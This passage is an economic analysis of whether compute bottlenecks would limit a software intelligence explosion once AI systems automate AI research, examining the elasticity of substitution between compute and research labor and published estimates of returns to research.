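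Compute and labor could also still be complements if the figures for their growth need adjusting. Better programming tools have made each researcher more productive, and a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments at once duplicates some findings. If only the square root of the extra compute counts, its growth since 2012 falls from eight orders of magnitude to four, about the same as the growth in labor. The history would then fit any value of σ. Nobody has measured either adjustment well, so they make complementarity possible but are not evidence for it.

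The most promising reply is that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, not raw compute. These experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow, so a leading laboratory may be able to run no more of them than it could ten years ago. Over that decade, research labor grew perhaps a hundredfold, or only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits.

If labor and experiments start with equal elasticities, a tenfold rise in labor per experiment at ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.7) lowers labor's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.28, and a hundredfold rise lowers it to 0.14. Extra researchers would have become less useful but still worth hiring, which is roughly what happened. The history is therefore strong evidence against a σ of 0.7 between labor and raw compute, but much weaker evidence against the same σ between labor and near-frontier experiments.

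Davidson argued in his note that near-frontier experiments can't be the bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were essential, he reasoned, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

The world total may be the wrong measure, though. A laboratory that once spent $1 million on its largest run and another $1 million on experiments could pay for 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the scale of that run. If it now spends $100 million on the largest run and $100 million on experiments, it can still pay for 1,000 at the same relative scale. Fewer organizations can afford to work this way, but progress at the leading ones need not have slowed.

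A thought experiment counts against the view that compute and research labor are strong complements in either model. If a laboratory had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought a tenth as fast and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, its research would presumably be several times slower, perhaps ten times. Chan and colleagues similarly expect that AI progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers who worked a tenth as fast. It would be odd if cutting labor slowed research this much but adding labor barely sped it up.

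The CES function allows such an asymmetry. At ρ = −0.4 and a = 1/2, a laboratory with a hundredth of the labor is 26 times slower, while one with a hundred times the labor is only 3.9 times faster. It seems suspicious that the curve bends right at the current level of human research labor. This may be because a laboratory that minimizes its costs tends to stay where both inputs are useful, which is near the bend.

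### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Near-frontier experiments matter only if smaller ones are a poor guide to what works at full scale. Some important methods do look unimpressive in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for training 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than tenfold, and others in the literature added less than another tenfold. They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including that advantage at the largest scale brought the total to 6,930-fold, so a laboratory that had run only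 small experiments would have missed most of the decade's progress.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, reached a similar conclusion. Josephson's team reviewed published model families from 2017 onward and sorted their innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They then tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, measuring how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without them. Three methods that help at any scale (layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) were together equivalent to 3.5 times the compute. Josephson compares this with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from innovations that need a lot of compute, to which he attributes perhaps 99 percent of past gains.

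The comparison is not fully direct, because the 10- to 50-fold figures come from the literature and the 3.5-fold figure comes from the team's own tests. Those tests all used one small model, so they couldn't show how any gain changes with scale. The study also left out methods applied after the main phase of training, where experiments often use smaller models. As Josephson acknowledges, nearly all the compute-dependent innovations the team found were the transformer and its derivatives. Both his conclusion and Gundlach and colleagues' therefore depend heavily on that one invention.

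Inventing the transformer took an experiment that was substantial for 2017 but small by today's standards. Its developers trained the larger of their two original models in three and a half days on eight chips, using less than a millionth of the compute that later went into Llama 3.1 405B.

A gain that grows with scale can still be predictable. Suppose a new method performs no better than the old one at 10^18 operations, but the old method would need twice the compute to match it at 10^20, four times at 10^22 and eight times at 10^24. A laboratory that tested the new method only at 10^18 operations would drop it. If the laboratory also tested it at 10^20, it would see the twofold gain and, if the pattern holds, could predict the eightfold gain with about a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a run at 10^24.

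Methods that work only above a certain scale are harder to find with small experiments. One researcher in Forethought's interviews gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, a few small tests would not have shown that it was useful.

Reasoning can sometimes replace large experiments. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it writes, attracted little notice in 2019 because small models had enough memory without it. Josephson counts it among the innovations that depend on compute. But an engineer who expected much larger models could have calculated the memory savings on paper and run an experiment only to check that quality didn't suffer. The more such cases there are, the more often research labor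 can replace large experiments.

Davidson suggests that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred H100s are less than 1 percent of the 16,000 that trained Llama 3.1 405B, but far more than most researchers can use. He thinks experiments of this size, guided by theory and judgment, are probably enough to identify the methods that work well at large scale. This partly concedes Davidson's point, since leading laboratories would then seldom need full-scale experiments. But if the useful size keeps rising with the largest runs, a fixed stock of chips will allow fewer useful experiments over time.

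In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, still called the evidence on compute mixed and said more data was needed. They cite scaling laws, such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, as proof that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. These laws predict how a known method improves with more compute, but not whether a new method will keep its lead over the old one. To find that out, researchers would have to compare both methods at several scales.

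Part of the gain from each good idea appears only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with no new chips would miss that part even if small experiments revealed every good idea. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list training compute as a possible bottleneck separate from compute for experiments.

### Laboratories with little compute

DeepSeek, in China, is the best-known laboratory to have done well with few chips. American export controls limited its access to the most advanced chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek made up the difference with a more compact form of attention, a mixture-of-experts design that uses only part of the model for each token, and less precise arithmetic. Its success suggests that research labor can replace a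 good deal of training compute.

The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence about research compute. The figure covers only the final run, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale, so the company needed a good number of chips to develop them. It also benefited from ideas that laboratories with more compute had published. If labor could easily replace experiments, one might expect Z.ai and MiniMax, which have far less compute than OpenAI, to put most of their research and development compute into final runs, but they use most of it for other work.

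*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute across the industry would affect AI systems' time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. The paper assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

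As a test, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with about the same slope. Models within a family share most of their algorithms, so the comparison shows how training compute affects capability, but not whether researchers with fewer chips would have taken longer to find those algorithms.

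## What follows if research labor becomes abundant and compute stays fixed

If AI systems learn to do a researcher's job, a laboratory could gain a huge workforce without buying more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce at OpenAI, whose chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one working day, and no chips are used to serve customers, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The low end of that range, 2 million, is a thousand times the staff of a laboratory with 2,000 researchers. New chip factories and data centers take years to build, so compute would stay roughly fixed in the first months.

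The extra labor would speed up research at once. Research might also keep accelerating, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion requires this feedback to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth equation

In Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic efficiency A, research input F is a CES function of research compute K and research labor L:

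dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

As before, λ is the penalty for duplicated work and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain in A takes more research than the last. Once AI systems do all the research, L is proportional to A.

How A grows depends on its total power on the right-hand side. Suppose dA/dt is proportional to A^m. If m is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time, and if m is exactly 1, it stays constant. If m is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is what Whitfill and Wu mean by explosive growth. For example, if dA/dt = A² per year and A starts at 1, A doubles in six months, doubles again in three, and becomes infinite at the end of the year. Physical limits would stop real progress long before that. Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth depend on σ.

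| σ | F as labor grows without limit | Condition for explosive growth | The same condition if φ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | Never met |
| 1 | Grows as L^(1−a) | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | (1 − a) × r > 1 |
| Above 1 | Becomes proportional to L | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

The last column uses the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

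When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps F, so in the long run only A^φ can raise the rate of improvement. Explosive growth then requires φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is 1, a 1 percent rise in A raises F by 1 − a percent, so compute's share weakens the feedback but doesn't stop it. When σ is above 1, labor can eventually replace compute, and the condition for explosive growth no longer depends on compute's share.

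These conditions describe what happens as A goes to infinity, so they are a poor guide when σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.99 and a = 1/2, the table rules out an explosion, but the ceiling is about 6 × 10^29 times the starting level, which is too high to affect any laboratory in practice.

### How long acceleration lasts

The growth rate of A is θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If A rises by 1 percent, the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers the growth rate by 1 − φ percent. The extra AI labor raises it by λ times labor's output elasticity. Progress therefore accelerates as long as

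r × (labor's output elasticity) > 1

If people still do part of the research, a 1 percent rise in A raises total research labor by less than 1 percent. When AI systems supply half of all research labor, the left-hand side is half as large.

Take a = 1/2 and ρ = −0.2, the value at which Forethought puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace, and suppose r is 3. Labor's output elasticity starts at 1/2, so the left-hand side starts at 1.5. The elasticity falls as labor grows and reaches 1/3 when L^(−0.2) has fallen to 1/2, which happens when labor has grown 32-fold. Acceleration then ends. In general, it ends when labor reaches

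[(1 − a)(r − 1)/a]^(−1/ρ)

times its starting amount. Because AI labor is proportional to A, algorithmic efficiency has also grown 32-fold by then. Progress continues afterwards, but at a falling percentage rate.

The acceleration is weak. By the time labor has grown 32-fold, research input F has risen 4.2-fold, but ideas have also become harder to find. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A therefore peaks at only 1.33 times its starting level. The table gives how much labor has grown when acceleration ends, with the peak growth rate as a multiple of the starting rate in brackets.

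| ρ | r = 2.5 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.8 (1.05) | 5.7 (1.15) | 16 (1.39) |
| −0.2 | 7.6 (1.11) | 32 (1.33) | 243 (1.92) |
| −0.1 | 58 (1.22) | 1,024 (1.76) | 59,049 (3.70) |

If r is 2 or less, acceleration doesn't start at all with a = 1/2.

A sudden arrival of AI researchers can greatly speed up a laboratory's research without starting self-sustaining acceleration. If labor jumps a thousandfold at ρ = −0.2, research immediately becomes 10.4 times as fast, but labor's output elasticity drops to 0.20. Progress would accelerate from there only if r were about 5 or more. With r = 3, it would slow down from its new speed.

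### If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

So far, a rise in A increases only the number of AI researchers. But a more efficient training method also makes it cheaper to train the models used in experiments. In a discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work, a critic argued that doubling A therefore doubles both inputs. Under constant returns, doubling both inputs doubles F, so

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(AK, AL)^λ = θ × A^(φ+λ) × F(K, L)^λ

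where L now stands for the initial amount of AI labor. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ > 1, or r > 1, whatever σ is. Even if compute and labor work only in fixed proportions, neither holds the other back, because both grow at the same rate.

Whitfill and Wu accepted the argument. Correcting for it, with A doubling every eight months, lowers their raw-compute estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and labor complements instead of substitutes. But the same correction also removes the reason complementarity would prevent an explosion.

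The argument fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments and the laboratory uses better algorithms to train more capable models. The effective compute each experiment needs then grows in proportion to A, which cancels the saving from better algorithms. The number of experiments stays fixed while AI labor grows, so the ceiling returns when σ is below 1.

A laboratory could try to get around the compute limit by keeping its target at today's level of capability for a while. As it learned to reach that level with less compute, it could run more experiments. Once it had a vast number of AI researchers, it could turn to more capable models. This would delay the gains in capability, and it works only if there is enough left to discover at the old target.

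Some algorithms also need large training runs to be useful at all. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A represents algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect. They add that past algorithms may favor large runs partly because laboratories expected ever more compute and had little reason to look for alternatives. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

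Experiments also need not become cheaper at the same rate as AI researchers. Experiments have mostly meant training models, while AI researchers run on inference compute, and some improvements help only one of the two. The forum discussion therefore moved to a version with two kinds of efficiency, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for AI labor:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

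dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

K_res is research compute and K_inf is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. If σ is below 1, F eventually follows the slower-growing input. In that case, unless φ_cog is above 1, the efficiency of AI labor explodes only if both φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ exceed 1. If σ is above 1, F follows the faster-growing input, and one of the sums exceeding 1 is enough.

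Suppose λ is 0.5, φ_cog is 0.7 and φ_exp is 0.4, so λ + φ is 1.2 for labor and 0.9 for experiments. The model predicts an explosion if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. If φ_exp were 0.6, both sums would exceed 1 and the model would predict an explosion at any σ. In this version, σ affects whether an explosion occurs only when one kind of efficiency has high enough returns to research and the other does not. The two rates could also converge, because a laboratory that spends more of its experimental compute on generating data would use more inference and less training.

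### What the estimates of r imply

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for several areas of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares their results with other estimates, including those by Erdil and colleagues (2024) for chess programs and by Davidson and Houlden (2025) based on computer vision. It also includes Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns.

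| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
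| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Paper counts are also a rough measure of research effort. Residual connections, a way of passing information past a layer, came to language models from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the effort behind these models. If research in the wider field grew more slowly than the number of papers counted, r is higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates could instead be too high, because compute grew rapidly in the same years and may have made possible some of the progress attributed to researchers.

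Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate that, after full automation and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This estimate depends on λ as well as r. Their averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of improvement. With the same r but λ = 0.5, the tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years.

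The calculation also leaves out compute. Ho and Whitfill use spending data to estimate compute's share of research spending at between 0.59 and 0.75, with a central value of about two thirds. If this share equals compute's output elasticity, labor's elasticity is one third, and acceleration under a Cobb–Douglas function requires r above 3. Multiplying the estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning by one third gives 0.63, 0.42 and 0.4. Only the very top of the range for language models still exceeds the 1 needed for acceleration. If compute's share is 0.87, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest, r would have to be almost 8.

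The higher share also lowers the ceiling and makes the initial speedup smaller. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up research 4.2-fold if a is 2/3, instead of 10.4-fold.

If σ is above 1, labor's output elasticity rises as labor grows, so progress can begin to accelerate even if it did not at first. With σ = 2, a = 2/3 and r = 1.5, acceleration begins after labor has grown 16-fold, and a sudden thousandfold jump would take the laboratory well past that point. If σ is below 1, the same jump makes further acceleration less likely.

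Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from the growth of OpenAI's inputs. Compute grew at a continuous annual rate of 1.3, staff at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, which means efficiency tripled each year. On a steady path, r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input. But what counts as research input depends on how much compute an experiment needs, so the same history gives different values of r. The table uses two thirds for compute's output elasticity.

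| Compute needed per experiment | Growth of research input | Implied r | Strength of feedback at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Falls as algorithms improve | 1.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rises with the largest training runs | 0.28 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The last column is r times the percentage rise in research input caused by a 1 percent rise in A. Progress accelerates if this product is above 1.

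In the second row, experiments need less compute, which strengthens the feedback. But it also means that past research input grew faster than it seemed to, so the same progress took more input and r is lower. For this history, the first two rows must give the same answer on whether progress accelerates at the start. They differ later, because in the second row a fixed number of experiments no longer limits what added labor can do.

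The third row assumes that research compute grew as fast as training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same. Growth in staff must then explain all the progress, which makes labor look very productive. But the acceleration would be brief if labor and experiments are complements. At σ = 0.5, it would end once labor had grown by 44 percent. The third row's assumption is therefore the most favorable to an intelligence explosion at the very beginning, even though it looks the worst for one in the long run.

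### How existing models treat compute

The AI Futures Model sets ρ at about −0.155, which gives a σ of about 0.87. With a = 1/2, the ceiling would be 88 times the starting level. The model also assumes diminishing returns to compute, so ten times the compute counts as less than ten times the input. This weakens the argument based on experiments needing less compute. If only the square root of compute counts, a fourfold rise in A only doubles the useful input from experiments. With σ below 1, this slower-growing input eventually limits progress, and an explosion requires r above 2 instead of above 1.

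*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute as the only driver of algorithmic progress, which in effect sets labor's output elasticity to zero. In this model, a million AI researchers would add nothing, so the model can't be used to test whether AI labor could make up for a slowdown in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by considering only the feedback's current strength. They multiply the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of algorithms on AI capability, and the effect of AI capability on research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in compute or human labor.

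They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling A at fixed training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points, if algorithms and training compute contribute to capability in the same way. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. With these values, progress accelerates on its own if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

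Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, in which case an average since early 2025 understates the current value.

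The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about r. The required gain is inversely proportional to r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the required gain is about 8 percent and progress would already meet it. If r is 0.58, the required gain is about 27 percent. The calibration therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

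The elasticities could also fall as AI labor grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. Agents may run out of easy ideas, which would limit the value of abundant AI labor even with plenty of compute. But the agents' results come from a single run, and better systems might get much further.

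*Efficiency vs Capability* leaves out research compute and uses σ to describe substitution between research tasks, some of which only people can do. In its model, an explosion requires AI systems both to become more efficient to run and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The returns to efficiency and capability must both exceed 1, and their baseline values are 1.07 and 3.45. When all inputs vary within plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations.

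Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about that result, compared with 45 percent for the speed of efficiency progress. Its share is small because σ affects only the returns on capability, which are comfortably above 1. Even if tasks were perfect complements, those returns would be about 1.35 at the baseline. Substitution between labor and research compute could still matter, because the model assumes that experiments never run short.

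In the model, an explosion can happen even though σ is below 1. As AI systems learn more tasks, the share of tasks that require people shrinks, which raises the ceiling set by human labor. At the paper's baseline σ of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Whitfill and Wu's CES function keeps compute's share parameter fixed, but if AI researchers found ways to do more of their work without experiments, the ceiling set by compute could rise similarly.

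### Which conclusions depend on σ

Whether progress accelerates right after a gradual handover to AI researchers depends on r and on labor's current output elasticity. One can estimate that elasticity from spending data without knowing σ. The value of σ determines how the elasticity changes as labor grows, and therefore how much a very large increase in labor raises output.

Suppose that research labor jumps a thousandfold, that A was tripling every year before the jump, and that a = 1/2 and λ = 1. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace the laboratory makes in the first year after the jump if experiments still need as much compute as before.

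| ρ | σ | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.3 | No limit after nine weeks |

Only the bottom right case meets the condition for acceleration. In all the others, the growth rate falls from the moment the new researchers start work, yet some still produce several years of progress in one year. In this model, a σ below 1 rules out explosive growth but still allows an extremely disruptive year.

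Reducing the compute each experiment needs can matter as much as σ. With ρ = −0.2 and r = 1, the laboratory makes 2.6 years of progress in a year if the compute per experiment stays the same. If it falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the laboratory keeps up 10.4 times its old pace all year and makes 10.4 years of progress.

These figures also leave out the time that experiments and training runs take. At ten times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Unless AI researchers can keep improving existing models without retraining them from scratch, much of what they discover would have to wait for the next run.
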